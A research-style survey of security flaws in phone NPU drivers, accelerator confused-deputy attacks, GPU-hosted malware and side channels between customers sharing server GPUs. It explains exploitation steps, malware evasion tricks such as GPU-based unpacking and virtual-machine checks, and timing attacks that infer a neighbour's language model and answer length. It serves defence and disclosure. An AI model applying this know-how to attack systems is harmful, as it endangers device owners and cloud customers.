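All eight flaws in the table affect kernel memory. Corrupting this memory at random usually just crashes the phone. To gain privileges, the attacker has to get something useful into the location that will be corrupted, such as a pointer that the kernel will later follow. Changing that pointer makes the kernel read or write wherever the attacker chooses, which lets the attacker remove the restrictions on the app.

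Jheng and colleagues exploited two of the flaws, CVE-2025-23099 and CVE-2025-23101, to access the operating system's memory. With the second, they also switched off SELinux, which enforces Android's rules on what each program may open, and got a command line with high privileges. The attacks were easier because Exynos phones don't randomise the operating system's location in physical memory.

The team reported the flaws in December 2024, and Samsung's chip division fixed all 13 by June 2025. Samsung's phone division refused to pay its usual rewards, saying that a separate company makes Exynos. The chip division paid one to three thousand per report, in a currency not specified in the slides. The split between divisions makes little difference to the phones' owners, because Samsung wrote the flawed code for its own phones, but it may make Exynos less attractive to researchers who live on such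 rewards.

### Older flaws in the same drivers

Attackers had already used an Exynos NPU flaw against real phones. According to Jin, an Android security researcher at Google, an attack tool from early 2021 exploited CVE-2022-22265, a double free in the NPU driver. The tool was adapted from published code for an earlier flaw in the same driver. Samsung fixed the double free in January 2022, and the US agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in September 2023, as the GCVE database records.

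In early 2021 any app could open the driver, and Jin reports that this changed in the middle of that year. But Jheng and colleagues later found rules that let ordinary apps open it, so the restriction either didn't cover every model or didn't last. The double free also came back, with CVE-2025-23102 affecting the same list in the driver's records as CVE-2022-22265.

Phone makers have also made different choices about the same driver. GitHub's *Fall of the machines* describes flaws in Qualcomm's NPU driver that affected Samsung phones such as the Galaxy S20. Google's Pixels were not affected because they didn't use that NPU and only root could open its driver.

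Zhang and colleagues found a subtler mistake in the Exynos firmware. After earlier flaws, Samsung had added checks on the numbers in an app's job. In CVE-2023-42483, the driver checked one of these numbers in memory that the app could still change. Suppose a list has four entries and the app's job refers to entry 2. The driver approves the 2, another thread of the app changes it to 9, and the firmware then uses the 9. Software can avoid this by copying the number into private memory first, then checking and using only the copy.

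The Exynos firmware had few defences once an attacker got in. The driver loaded it without checking a signature, its data sat at fixed addresses, and the control processor would run code stored among that data. Zhang and colleagues could therefore run their own code on the NPU. This doesn't by itself give control of the phone, because the IOMMU still limits which memory the NPU can reach.

Their attack on Qualcomm's NPU driver gained root access on a Galaxy S20 5G. An app could ask the driver to unload the same neural network twice at once. The driver waited up to 20 seconds for the firmware to answer each request and accepted other requests in the meantime. Whichever request finished first deleted the network and everything waiting for it, including the other request, which the driver then used after it had been freed. The talk also lists five flaws in Apple's Neural Engine, the NPU in iPhones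 and Macs. In one of them, the software read a number twice, and the number could change between the reads.

### How an app borrows the accelerator's access

In a confused-deputy attack, an app gives the NPU a memory address that the app can't access itself. The NPU has no information about the app's memory permissions, so it reads or writes there.

Suppose a malicious app owns memory pages 20 and 21, a banking app owns page 60, and the operating system uses page 90. In a normal job, the NPU reads a photo from page 20 and writes its result to page 21. The malicious app changes the input address to 60 and chooses a model that copies its input to its output. The NPU then copies the banking app's data to page 21, where the malicious app can read it. If the app changes the output address to 90 instead, the NPU overwrites part of the operating system.

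Whether this works depends on the IOMMU, and on whether the driver gives each app its own table of permitted pages:

| Request from the malicious app | No IOMMU | IOMMU with one table for all apps | IOMMU with a table for each app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read its own page 20 | Works | Works | Works |
| Read the banking app's page 60 | Works | Works if the banking app also uses the NPU | Blocked |
| Write to the operating system's page 90 | Works | Blocked | Blocked |

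The shared table stops the most dangerous request but not the theft.

Linux already has much of what a correct setup needs. *Demystifying Linux NPU Subsystem* (2025), a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, shows a shared buffer with one address for the CPU and another for the NPU. The IOMMU translates the NPU's address. The driver still has to give each app a separate table and make sure the NPU uses the right table for each job.

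Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that the IOMMU only separates whole pages. If the driver puts small buffers from two apps in the same 4 KB page, either app's job can read both. Linux also often delays removing old permissions from the IOMMU to save time, so a device may briefly keep access to memory that has been reused.

The attacker doesn't need a malicious app if a legitimate one has a flaw, which matters for cameras, machines and other devices on which nobody installs apps. Danduri demonstrated the attack with an image-recognition program on a chip from NXP, which makes processors for cars and industrial equipment. The attack required corrupting only four bytes of the program's memory, the length of a 32-bit address.

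The GPU maker Imagination Technologies (2026) has confirmed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-58409. An ordinary program could pass the driver a disguised buffer and make the GPU write to arbitrary pages of physical memory, including pages used by the operating system. The company fixed the flaw by changing the driver.

### Six of seven accelerators

Danduri and Machiry looked for the confused-deputy problem in accelerators from seven companies (Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip). Chip makers publish little about how these accelerators handle memory, so the researchers built DeputyHunt, a tool that uses a large language model to help gather that information. DeputyHunt combines static analysis, which examines code without running it, with dynamic analysis, which observes the software as it runs.

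The attack was feasible on six of the seven. The researchers estimate that the attack affects more than 128 chip designs and more than 100 million devices. The companies acknowledged the findings, which have the identifier CVE-2025-66425.

These totals measure how widely makers have used the affected designs. The number of devices an attacker could take over is probably smaller, because the attacker must first run or hijack a program on the device, and that program must be allowed to use the accelerator. These conditions are much easier to meet on a phone full of downloaded apps than on a sealed camera with one program. However, owners rarely update embedded devices, so flaws in them can last for years.

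The study points to a design problem that several companies share, whereas Samsung could fix its Exynos mistakes with a few small checks.

### Checking what the accelerator may touch

Danduri's talk proposes two remedies. The driver could check every address in a job before passing the job on, or the accelerator could request confirmation from the CPU before using each address.

Checking addresses in the driver needs no new hardware. Linux does this for Arm's Ethos-U NPUs, though the missing check on on-chip memory showed how easily a programmer can overlook one kind of address. A more basic obstacle is that many makers keep their command format secret and build the commands in closed-source software inside the app. These makers would have to reveal the format, because the driver can't check addresses it can't find. The driver also has to stop the app from changing the commands after the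 check, or it will repeat the mistake in CVE-2023-42483. This is harder on the NXP chip, where apps write commands straight into memory shared with the NPU to avoid the delay of going through the driver.

The defence in *Speed Kills*, which validates accesses on demand, made jobs about 15% slower in the accelerator simulator gem5-SALAM. Danduri and Machiry call this slowdown minimal. It would be acceptable for sorting photos, but a maker that advertises its NPU's speed may be reluctant to give up 15%. The slowdown on a real chip could be larger or smaller, depending on how often a model moves to new memory and how quickly the CPU can respond.

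*WADJET* (2026) proposes authorising each job as a whole before it starts on accelerators built from FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Authorising a job once should add less overhead than authorising it repeatedly as it runs, but it can cover only addresses known in advance.

If the chip has an IOMMU, configuring it correctly is better than relying on checks in the driver, because an IOMMU checks every memory access in hardware and doesn't need to parse the commands. For chips already on sale without one, driver checks are the only realistic option.

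### A video chip that exposed the whole operating system

Google Project Zero found the same kind of mistake about memory limits in the Pixel 10, in the driver for the chip's video decoder rather than an NPU.

Software controls the video component through a small area of registers. The component's driver lets a program map this area into its own memory, but the driver didn't check the size of the requested mapping. Suppose the registers occupy pages 100 to 103 and the operating system begins at page 500. A program that asked for 1,000 pages got the four register pages and the next 996, including the operating system, which it could then change. An IOMMU wouldn't have helped, because the accesses came from the CPU through a mapping the driver had allowed.

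Finding this took two hours, and writing a complete exploit took less than a day. As on Exynos phones, the operating system is always at the same physical address, so the attacker doesn't have to search for it.

Project Zero reached the driver through the process that decodes media rather than through an ordinary app. It combined the driver flaw with one in Dolby's decoder that let an attacker take over that process without any action by the phone's owner. Together, the two flaws gave an attacker root access. A patch for the Dolby flaw was available by January 2026.

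Project Zero reported the driver flaw on 24 November 2025. Google rated it High and fixed it in 71 days, compared with about six months for the Exynos flaws. The researcher had never seen an Android driver flaw patched within 90 days of reporting it. But five months earlier, Project Zero had found a flaw with identical consequences in BigWave, a video driver written by the same developers. The developers had evidently not checked their other driver for obvious mistakes.

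### How Intel rates flaws in laptop NPUs

Laptop NPUs have driver flaws too, though the ones Intel has published are milder. Intel (2026) listed three in an advisory on 10 February, and its next NPU advisory, on 12 May, listed two more. Both advisories have an overall rating of Medium, as did Intel's advisory of November 2025.

The scores come from CVSS, a standard that rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on answers to a fixed set of questions. Two versions are in use, and they can give the same flaw quite different scores.

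| Flaw | Possible effect | Score, version 4.0 | Score, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32735 | Denial of service | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| CVE-2025-35992 | Denial of service, through a harder attack | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| CVE-2025-33030 | Limited data corruption | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| CVE-2026-20754 | Denial of service | 6.9 | Not given |
| CVE-2026-20718 | Privilege escalation | 5.4 | Not given |

The last flaw can give an attacker extra rights, but it scores lower than CVE-2026-20754, which only stops the machine or its NPU from working, because it is in the driver's installer and requires special conditions, a complex attack and the user's active participation. Any local program can exploit CVE-2026-20754 without help.

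STAR Labs' advisory on CVE-2025-23107 (2025) gives that Exynos flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.8, compared with 5.5 for Intel's CVE-2025-32735. Both attacks are simple, need ordinary local privileges and require no user interaction. The scores differ only because the Intel flaw affects just availability, while the Exynos flaw can also expose and change data.

Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. GCVE lists CVE-2022-22265, the Exynos flaw in the 2021 attack tool, with a score of only 5.0. Different scorers can also rate the same flaw differently. *CVE-2025-23107* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a score of 8.6 instead of 7.8. For most laptop owners, the advice is to install the update whatever the score. Intel's May fixes are in driver version 1.26.0 for Linux and 32.0.100.4511 for Windows.

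### What researchers have not tested

Most published NPU flaws are in drivers, with some in firmware, partly because drivers are much easier to study than the hardware. Researchers can often read a driver's source code or compare the driver before and after a patch, and mistakes show up as crashes. Makers document little of the hardware, and apps usually can't run their own programs on it.

Side-channel research on the NPUs in commercial phones is especially scarce. In 2025, Kurian and colleagues described attacks on commercial machine-learning accelerators as "largely unexplored". Both their work and the attack by Pankner and colleagues used emissions from Google's Edge TPU, which is available on a development board that researchers can open and probe. A phone's NPU shares a chip with the CPU, the GPU and often a modem, so its signal would be harder to isolate.

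The software attacks also don't show whether NPUs leak in these ways, because Trail of Bits tested GPUs for leftover data and Xu and colleagues watched a language model on the M1's GPU. Both kinds of leak are plausible, since NPUs also have fast on-chip memory that successive jobs reuse, and many share main memory with the CPU. An app that can submit only compiled models would find it harder to read uncleared memory than one that can write its own GPU kernels. It could still time its own jobs while another app uses the NPU, which would be a simple first experiment.

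## Malware that runs code on the GPU

Some malware uses the GPU to hide. Antivirus programs and analysts' tools mostly examine main memory and code written for the CPU, so they can miss what happens on the GPU. Researchers have built elaborate demonstrations of this since 2010, including a keylogger that reads the keyboard from the GPU. Two criminal campaigns documented in 2025 each ran only one tiny GPU kernel, mainly to stop the malware from unpacking on analysts' virtual machines.

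Malware can use CUDA or OpenCL to unpack hidden code on the GPU, store data in GPU memory, or spy on other programs through the GPU's direct access to main memory (DMA). Unpacking code and storing data require only ordinary user rights, but to spy through DMA, the malware must first control the operating system or exploit a flaw like those in the phone drivers. Some criminals use victims' GPUs for their speed. McAfee Labs (2015) reported that Trojans had been mining Bitcoin on them for at least four years.

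### Unpacking code on the GPU

Malware authors often pack their programs, which means compressing or encrypting the code so that scanners don't recognise the file. A short routine unpacks the code when the program starts. In *GPU-Assisted Malware* (2010), Vasiliadis, Polychronakis and Ioannidis moved this routine to an NVIDIA GPU.

The malware put its packed code in a buffer that both the CPU and the GPU could use. A GPU kernel then unpacked the code by combining each byte with a key using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, the key 0011 turns the code 0110 into 0101 in the packed file, and applying the key again restores 0110. The CPU then ran the unpacked code.

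None of this required administrator rights. Before unpacking, the only readable CPU code was the few instructions that filled the buffer and started the GPU kernel. Afterwards, the whole program was in main memory, where a scanner could find it. *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) points out that the buffer also stands out because the CPU can write to it and run code from it, and a device can access it.

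A second prototype exposed less of its code by unpacking one function at a time and encrypting it again with a new random key after use. The keys stayed in GPU memory, which the CPU could not access, so a single copy of main memory would contain only part of the program in readable form. Vasiliadis and colleagues acknowledged that a determined analyst could still recover the whole program.

The GPU step also kept the malware from running in virtual machines, because at the time these simulated only a basic graphics card without CUDA. Analysts usually run suspicious files in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can easily reset.

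### Reading the keyboard by DMA

The same three researchers helped build the first known GPU keylogger, described in *You Can Type, but You Can't Hide* (Ladakis, Koromilas and colleagues, 2013). It relies on an eight-byte buffer in which Linux keeps the keys currently pressed on a USB keyboard. The buffer belongs to the operating system, and its location changes whenever the computer restarts.

The attacker therefore needs full control of the operating system briefly at the start. A small kernel module searches memory for the buffer, which takes up to 3.2 seconds on a 32-bit computer. It then changes the page table of an ordinary process so that one of the process's pages maps to the buffer. The process shares this page with the GPU through CUDA and gives up its own access. The module then removes itself, but the GPU can still read the buffer by DMA.

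Even fast typists hold a key down for about 100 milliseconds, so the keylogger had the GPU check the keyboard buffer every 90 milliseconds. Each check took about 0.005 milliseconds. The keylogger used about 0.1% of the CPU's time and far less of the GPU's. It stored the keystrokes in GPU memory and could search them there for credit-card numbers.

One process has to keep running on the CPU to start the GPU kernel for each check. A GPU kernel that ran continuously would have frozen the screen, because the GPUs of the time couldn't interrupt a job to draw the display. The CPU process's executable was under 4 KB, and Ladakis and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide its code inside a legitimate process.

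An attacker with full control of the operating system has easier ways to record typing, but this method leaves the operating system's code unchanged, so tools that check that code for tampering do not detect it.

### Jellyfish and its critics

In May 2015 a group called Team JellyFish published three GPU malware projects on GitHub:

- **Jellyfish** was a rootkit, or malware that hides its presence, for Linux. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cyberhack Hides Malicious Code in Your Graphics Card's VRAM* (2021), it used LD_PRELOAD, a Linux feature that makes a program load a chosen library before its others. It ran with user rights.
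- **Demon** was a version of the 2013 keylogger, as Security Affairs' *GPU-based malware, the evolution of rootkits and keyloggers* reports. It needed a module in the operating-system kernel to find the keyboard buffer.
- **WIN_JELLY** was a remote-control tool for Windows that stored code in GPU memory and could copy it back to main memory after a restart.

The group claimed that GPU malware could read main memory, delete its own files from the computer and survive a restart, and that analysts had no tools to examine it. News reports repeated these claims. McAfee Labs, then part of Intel, checked them with Intel's graphics engineers and found most of the claims overstated.

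The claim about restarts was the most misleading. Data may stay in GPU memory when a computer restarts without losing power, but the code doesn't keep running. A program on the CPU has to start again to fetch and use the data, and security software can find that program.

Deleting every trace from the CPU also causes problems. By default, Windows resets the graphics card if a job blocks it for more than two seconds. Malware can raise this limit, but ordinary programs have no reason to do so, and the screen would still freeze. Reading the operating system's memory requires the same high privileges as an ordinary rootkit, and Windows had become much better at protecting those privileges.

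McAfee Labs agreed that there were few tools for analysing GPU malware, but *Digital Forensics and Security Vulnerabilities in GPU*, a Purdue University dissertation, describes reverse-engineering both WIN_JELLY and Demon.

McAfee had an interest in reassuring people, because it sold security software and its owner made GPUs. Its main point is still convincing for an ordinary desktop PC, and the 2013 keylogger had the same limitation. McAfee's point is less convincing for other machines. In *The Impact of GPU-Assisted Malware on Memory Forensics*, Balzarotti, Di Pietro and Villani (2015) describe tests on an Intel GPU under Linux. With administrator rights, they switched off the time limit, started an endless GPU kernel and killed the process that launched it. The GPU kernel kept running and kept changing a number in another program's memory.

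This would freeze the screen on a PC with one GPU, but the user might notice nothing on a server without a screen or on a laptop that draws its display with a second GPU. McAfee Labs mentioned the same exceptions.

### A technique for sale in 2021

On 8 August 2021, a seller on a hacker forum advertised a method of hiding malware in a graphics card, and by 25 August the seller reported having sold it. According to TechSpot (2021), the method worked on Windows PCs with OpenCL 2.0 or later, and the seller named GPUs from AMD, NVIDIA and Intel. The malware research group vx-underground said the technique let the GPU run programs from its own memory, and the group promised to demonstrate it.

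The advertisement is weak evidence, and its description of the technique is ambiguous. GPUs can't run ordinary Windows programs because they use different instructions from a CPU, so the malware either included code written for the GPU or stored a normal program in GPU memory and ran it on the CPU. In both cases, a process on the CPU would have had to set up the work through OpenCL, which doesn't require administrator rights. The advertisement can't establish whether the technique needed higher privileges for anything else, or how well it hid that process.

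### Hiding in the driver or the GPU's microcode

Zhu and colleagues developed two attacks to test how well an attacker could hide on an NVIDIA GPU after controlling the operating system only briefly.

The first changes NVIDIA's driver while it is running. The driver normally checks which memory a program may share with the GPU. The altered driver works as usual until an ordinary program makes a certain series of invalid requests, and then lets that program's GPU kernel access any page of main memory. In tests, a GPU kernel used this to raise a process's privileges and to change another program's code in memory that was supposed to be read-only. No malicious process has to keep running between attacks, but a tool that checks the operating system's code could detect the altered driver.

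The second attack leaves fewer traces. NVIDIA's cards contain several small processors for jobs such as managing power and switching between programs. Each runs microcode, a type of firmware that the driver loads when it starts the GPU. Zhu and colleagues added 4 KB of their own code to one of these processors. The code regularly checked a few locations in GPU memory for a secret pattern.

To trigger the attack, a program with ordinary rights filled 3 GB of GPU memory with the pattern. The altered microcode then used DMA to give a chosen command line higher privileges. It recognised the pattern in all ten trials. Until the trigger, the attack needed no process on the CPU, and the researchers found no sign of the microcode in main memory or the GPU's normal memory. The small processor's own memory can be read, but the researchers knew of no security tool that read it.

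The full microcode attack worked with an open-source driver on a Tesla C2075, a card from NVIDIA's older Fermi generation. With NVIDIA's official microcode, Zhu and colleagues showed only that they could insert simple code. Restarting the computer with a clean driver should remove the infection because the driver reloads the microcode. From its Maxwell generation onwards, NVIDIA required signed microcode for sensitive functions, and the researchers expected this to hinder or prevent the attack.

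They also found a way around the IOMMU by exploiting its cache of recently used permissions. The attacker adds a forbidden permission to the IOMMU's table, has the GPU use it so that it enters the cache, and then deletes it from the table. The cached copy keeps working until newer permissions replace it.

| Network activity | How long the GPU kept its access |
|---|---|
| Idle connection | More than a day |
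| Web radio | One hour |
| Low-resolution video | One minute |

Using the permission at regular intervals kept it in the cache for longer, but the method failed during higher-resolution video. It also requires Linux's "strict" IOMMU mode, which removes cached permissions one at a time, whereas the default mode regularly empties the whole cache. An attacker who controls the operating system can switch modes by changing a single value.

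Zhu and colleagues concluded that GPUs are a security threat even in computers with an IOMMU, because they have extensive access to the hardware and their designs are secret and poorly documented. This is a good argument that a GPU can help an attacker stay hidden, but the GPU doesn't make the first break-in any easier, since both attacks start with control of the operating system.

Their study also shows that GPUs protect secrets poorly from someone who controls the operating system. PixelVault, an earlier proposal, stored encryption keys in GPU registers to protect them from a compromised operating system. Zhu and colleagues used NVIDIA's debugger to read a key from the registers of a running GPU kernel. An investigator could use the debugger to examine malware running on a GPU.

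### CoffeeLoader's one step on the GPU

Criminals have used the GPU much more simply. *CoffeeLoader*, a March 2025 report by the security company Zscaler, describes a Windows program that the company discovered and that first appeared around September 2024. The program, also called CoffeeLoader, installs other malware, including Rhadamanthys, which steals information.

Its packer, which Zscaler calls Armoury, imitates Armoury Crate, a legitimate ASUS utility. Armoury sends an encoded block of data to the GPU, where an OpenCL kernel applies XOR, as in the 2010 prototype. The result goes back to the CPU, which uses it to decrypt and run the actual malware. This works on any GPU that supports OpenCL and needs no special rights.

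CoffeeLoader's other techniques all run on the CPU. For example, it encrypts itself in memory while it waits for its next task, and it forges the record of which functions called one another to hide the source of a request from security software. Reports that describe CoffeeLoader as malware that resides on the GPU are therefore wrong.

The GPU step also adds little protection against an analyst who reads the code. The packer contains both strings it uses to make the XOR key, so the analyst can do the same calculation on a CPU. The GPU step seems intended to stop automated analysis on virtual machines without OpenCL. This doesn't always work, since Zscaler says its automated analysis system detected the campaign.

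### How GPUGate checks for a real graphics card

Arctic Wolf's *GPUGate Malware* describes a campaign that the security company discovered on 19 August 2025. The attackers bought Google ads aimed at people looking for GitHub Desktop, a tool for programmers. The ads led to a page on the real GitHub site where the attackers had changed the download links. Victims, mainly IT workers in Western Europe, received a fake installer of about 128 MB, too large for many online analysis services.

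The installer contained a program encrypted with AES. A GPU kernel chose the key by counting the characters in the graphics card's name. It supplied the correct key if there were at least ten and a false one otherwise. The malware stopped if it found no usable GPU.

Arctic Wolf explains that graphics cards in virtual machines often have short, generic names. But its own example, "VMware SVGA", would pass the test, because it has 10 characters by Arctic Wolf's count and 11 with the space. The need for a GPU that runs OpenCL is probably the more effective barrier.

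Both keys are written in the GPU kernel, which the attackers hid with a simple XOR. Arctic Wolf says the method makes standard analysis systems ineffective. This may be true of systems that only run the file and record its behavior, but an analyst who decodes the kernel can read the correct key without a graphics card.

After decryption, the attack continued on the CPU. A script requested administrator rights through the usual Windows prompt, which someone installing software would expect to see. It then made Microsoft Defender ignore several folders, set itself to run at every login and downloaded more malware. Arctic Wolf suspects the attackers wanted to steal passwords or install ransomware, but it doesn't report seeing either on the Windows machines. The same website gave Mac users AMOS Stealer, an existing password-stealing program.

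### Finding malware that uses the GPU

Traces on the CPU are usually the easiest to find, and security software can detect them without examining the GPU. CoffeeLoader creates files and, in some versions, a scheduled task with names that imitate ASUS software, and it injects its code into the Windows process dllhost.exe. GPUGate adds exclusions to Microsoft Defender and creates a task called "WinSvcUpd". Arctic Wolf's published detection rules also search files for the malware's error messages, such as "No OpenCL GPU devices found".

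Monitoring the GPU itself is less reliable. On Linux, a process must open the GPU's device file before using it, so security software can identify which programs open the file, but not what their GPU kernels are for. High GPU use on an idle computer may indicate a cryptocurrency miner, but the 2013 keylogger used the GPU too little to stand out. Ladakis and colleagues also doubted that a method for detecting large DMA transfers would catch a program that reads eight bytes at a time.

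Investigators can copy a computer's main memory and search it for traces of GPU work. Balzarotti and colleagues tested what such a copy reveals when malware on an Intel GPU uses different hiding techniques.

| What the malware does | Rights needed | Shows which processes use the GPU | Shows their GPU code | Shows what memory that code can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the GPU normally | User | Yes | Yes | Yes |
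| Switches off the time limit | Administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Also ends its CPU process | Administrator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changes the GPU's page table | Administrator, plus knowledge of the driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deletes the driver's record of the job | Administrator, plus knowledge of the driver | No | No | No |

In the last case, the investigator would also have to copy memory reserved for the GPU, which standard tools skip to avoid crashing the computer. Even a "yes" for the GPU code depends on understanding the driver's internal records, which differ between manufacturers, and many drivers are closed-source.

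This became easier for NVIDIA GPUs after the company published the source code of some of its Linux drivers in 2022. In *A step in a new direction*, Bowen, Case and colleagues (2024) used that code to work out how the closed-source version stores its records. They then wrote extensions for Volatility, a popular memory-analysis program, that help find processes that have used the GPU. The extensions search main memory, so they can miss malware whose only traces are on the card. Bowen and colleagues knew of no malware in real use that hid inside a GPU.

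Automated analysis systems could counter CoffeeLoader's and GPUGate's tricks by providing a GPU that runs OpenCL, or a convincing simulation of one. Ladakis and colleagues recommended simulation in 2013 because it would also let analysts follow what a GPU kernel does. Sharing a real GPU among virtual machines lets the malware run but doesn't show analysts what the kernel is doing.

Companies can also limit which programs run. McAfee Labs recommends application whitelisting, which blocks any program an administrator hasn't approved. This would stop an unknown installer before it could reach the GPU, although attackers may still get in through an approved program. A narrower rule could allow GPU computing only for programs that need it, such as video editors and local AI models. An installer that starts an OpenCL kernel would then be a clear warning sign. This rule would be practical on an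 office computer with a fixed set of programs, but harder to maintain for the developers GPUGate targeted, who regularly install new tools and often have good reasons to use the GPU.

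## Leaks and escapes on servers that share GPUs

An attacker can target other customers on a shared server by renting space on the same machine, without infecting anyone's computer. By timing shared hardware, one customer can learn which language model another is running and how long its answers are, but not their content. Flaws in the software that connects containers to the GPU are rarer but much more serious, because a single malicious container can use one to take over the whole server.

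### Four ways to share a GPU

Server GPUs are expensive, and many jobs need only part of one. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes small speech models that each occupy an entire GPU while using a fraction of its memory. Operators can put several customers on one GPU in four main ways.

| Method | How it works | What each customer has alone | What customers still share |
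|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Customers take turns | Page tables, and the compute units during a turn | Memory, caches and the effects of errors |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Customers' GPU kernels run at the same time | A portion of the cores and memory | Caches, video circuits and the memory's clock speed |
| Virtual GPU | Each customer has a virtual machine | An operating system and a GPU driver | Parts of the GPU, such as address-translation caches |
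| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | The hardware is in fixed partitions | Compute units, L2 cache and memory | The link to the CPU and, with containers, the driver |

NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that time-slicing provides no memory or fault isolation. Page tables still keep one program from reading another's data, but no customer has a reserved share of memory, and one customer's error can disrupt the others. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scheduling of turns on the GPU can also leak information through a side channel.

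*Veiled Pathways* found that, under MPS, information leaks through changes in the memory's clock speed and through how busy the GPU's video encoder, video decoder and JPEG decoder are. None of these attacks needed root privileges. Jin, Guo and Zhang found leaks in virtual GPUs too, using Prime+Probe between virtual machines on the GPU's translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), small caches of recent address translations.

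MIG provides the strongest separation of the four. NVIDIA introduced it in 2020 with the A100, and the company's current data-centre GPUs can be split into up to seven partitions. According to NVIDIA's user guide, each partition has its own path through the entire memory system, including its own section of the L2 cache. One customer therefore can't displace another's data from that cache, so ordinary Prime+Probe fails. This separation doesn't have to reduce throughput. In NVIDIA's test of a voice service on an A100, MIG handled about 1.00 requests per second per GPU, compared with 0.76 for time-slicing.

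### How memory barriers cross MIG partitions

Gu, Levine and colleagues found in *Behind Bars* that a partitioned L2 cache can still leak. Their attack uses memory barriers, instructions that keep memory operations in order. Suppose one thread writes the number 42 and then sets a flag to show that it is ready. A GPU may complete the two writes in either order, so another thread could see the flag and read the old number. A barrier between the writes makes the GPU finish the first before it starts the second.

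Gu and colleagues ran a simple counting loop in one partition and used NVIDIA's profiler, which counts hardware events, to record barriers in the L2 cache. The loop issued no barriers, and the profiler counted fewer than 1,000. When a program in another partition issued barriers constantly, the count rose to as many as 194,000. They think each barrier triggers an operation in every partition's L2 cache.

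An attacker usually can't run the profiler, which requires special rights, but can time memory reads instead. A barrier in one partition slightly delays reads in the others. The timing of ordinary reads varies too much to reveal this delay reliably, so the attack uses an undocumented type of read with steadier timing. When the neighbour launched GPU kernels continuously, these reads took about 0.7% longer, or roughly 11 clock cycles on top of 1,570. The attacker averages thousands of simultaneous reads to detect the difference.

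On the newer GPUs in the study, launching a GPU kernel triggers barriers. A single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open language model, launched about 19,000 kernels. The attacker can't see what the kernels calculate, but the timing of the launches depends on the model and on what it is doing.

Gu and colleagues recorded 300 three-second traces of each of 20 language models and trained a classifier to tell the models apart. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94.3%.

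The same traces reveal the length of a model's answer. Processing the prompt uses relatively long GPU kernels, while writing the answer uses a rapid series of short ones for each token. GPT-Neo took 1.70 to 1.92 seconds to write answers of 30 to 32 tokens, or about 0.06 seconds per token, so a writing phase of three seconds means an answer of about 50 tokens. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attacker found the exact length 97.4% of the time.

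The length of the prompt is harder to measure, and for Llama 3.2 1B the first phase is too short for this measurement. When the lengths of both the prompt and the answer are available, they hint at the task. For example, a long prompt with a short answer might be a request for a summary.

| GPU | Barriers affect other partitions | Launching a GPU kernel triggers barriers | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
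| A30 and A100 (Ampere) | Yes | No | Covert channel |
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Yes | Yes | Covert channel and spying on language models |

The newer generation leaks more, even though NVIDIA designed that generation's MIG to support confidential computing, which is meant to protect a customer's data from everyone else on the server. The researchers could not test the two features together because the driver that combines them was not available to them. Their results were the same with drivers released from August 2024 to July 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report in July 2025 and asked them to wait three months before publishing.

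The length attack works best when the victim's model handles one request at a time. If it handles several at once, the attacker can see when answers end but can't tell which request each belongs to. Gu and colleagues reasonably expect customers who rent a partition to run small personal services, but a company could also rent one for a chatbot with many users.

Other customers also add noise. Two cooperating programs could exchange up to 1.57 kilobits per second with nothing else on the GPU, but this fell to 0.77 when two more programs each launched 3,000 GPU kernels per second. A victim could defend itself by renting a second partition and issuing random barriers from it to add noise. Combining many short GPU kernels into a few long ones would also hide the rhythm, but developers can't easily do this with closed-source libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN.

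### What else MIG partitions share

Attacks on MIG before *Behind Bars* used parts of the system that MIG doesn't divide. One exploited TLBs on Ampere GPUs, but it worked only while the victim was loading a model, and NVIDIA says Hopper GPUs prevent it. Others, including one in *Veiled Pathways*, measured traffic on PCIe, the link between the GPU and the rest of the computer. These attacks reveal little about a model that fits entirely in GPU memory, because running it sends hardly any data over the link.

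*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a newer leak in NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an Arm CPU with a Hopper GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU uses each region of main memory. When a count reaches 256, the driver moves that region's data to the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. All MIG partitions share one pool of counters, which runs out when programs use about 360 to 380 regions.

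The receiver reads one of its own pages 254 times and then waits. If the sender in another partition does nothing, two more reads bring the count to 256 and the page moves. If the sender uses hundreds of other pages during the wait, the chip reassigns the receiver's counter, and two more reads have no effect. The receiver times its reads to see whether the page moved, which gives it one bit of the message. This channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors.

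The researchers also measured how quickly the driver moved pages, because it responds more slowly when busy with another customer's work. They used these delays to estimate how many tokens that customer's language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

NVIDIA said it doesn't consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since the attack doesn't recover text. But keeping customers on separate NVLink connections doesn't prevent the attack, which relies on shared counters and a shared driver. Virtual GPUs would give each customer a separate driver, but GH200 operators can't use them because NVIDIA doesn't support them on Arm systems.

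### Timing another customer's GPU through main memory

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the leaks inside the chip, but GPUs in one server still share other hardware. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) showed attacks between GPUs connected by NVLink, and *NVBleed* (2025) used the traffic on NVLink itself, partly by reading performance counters that were open to ordinary users. An operator can avoid these attacks by not connecting different customers' GPUs through NVLink.

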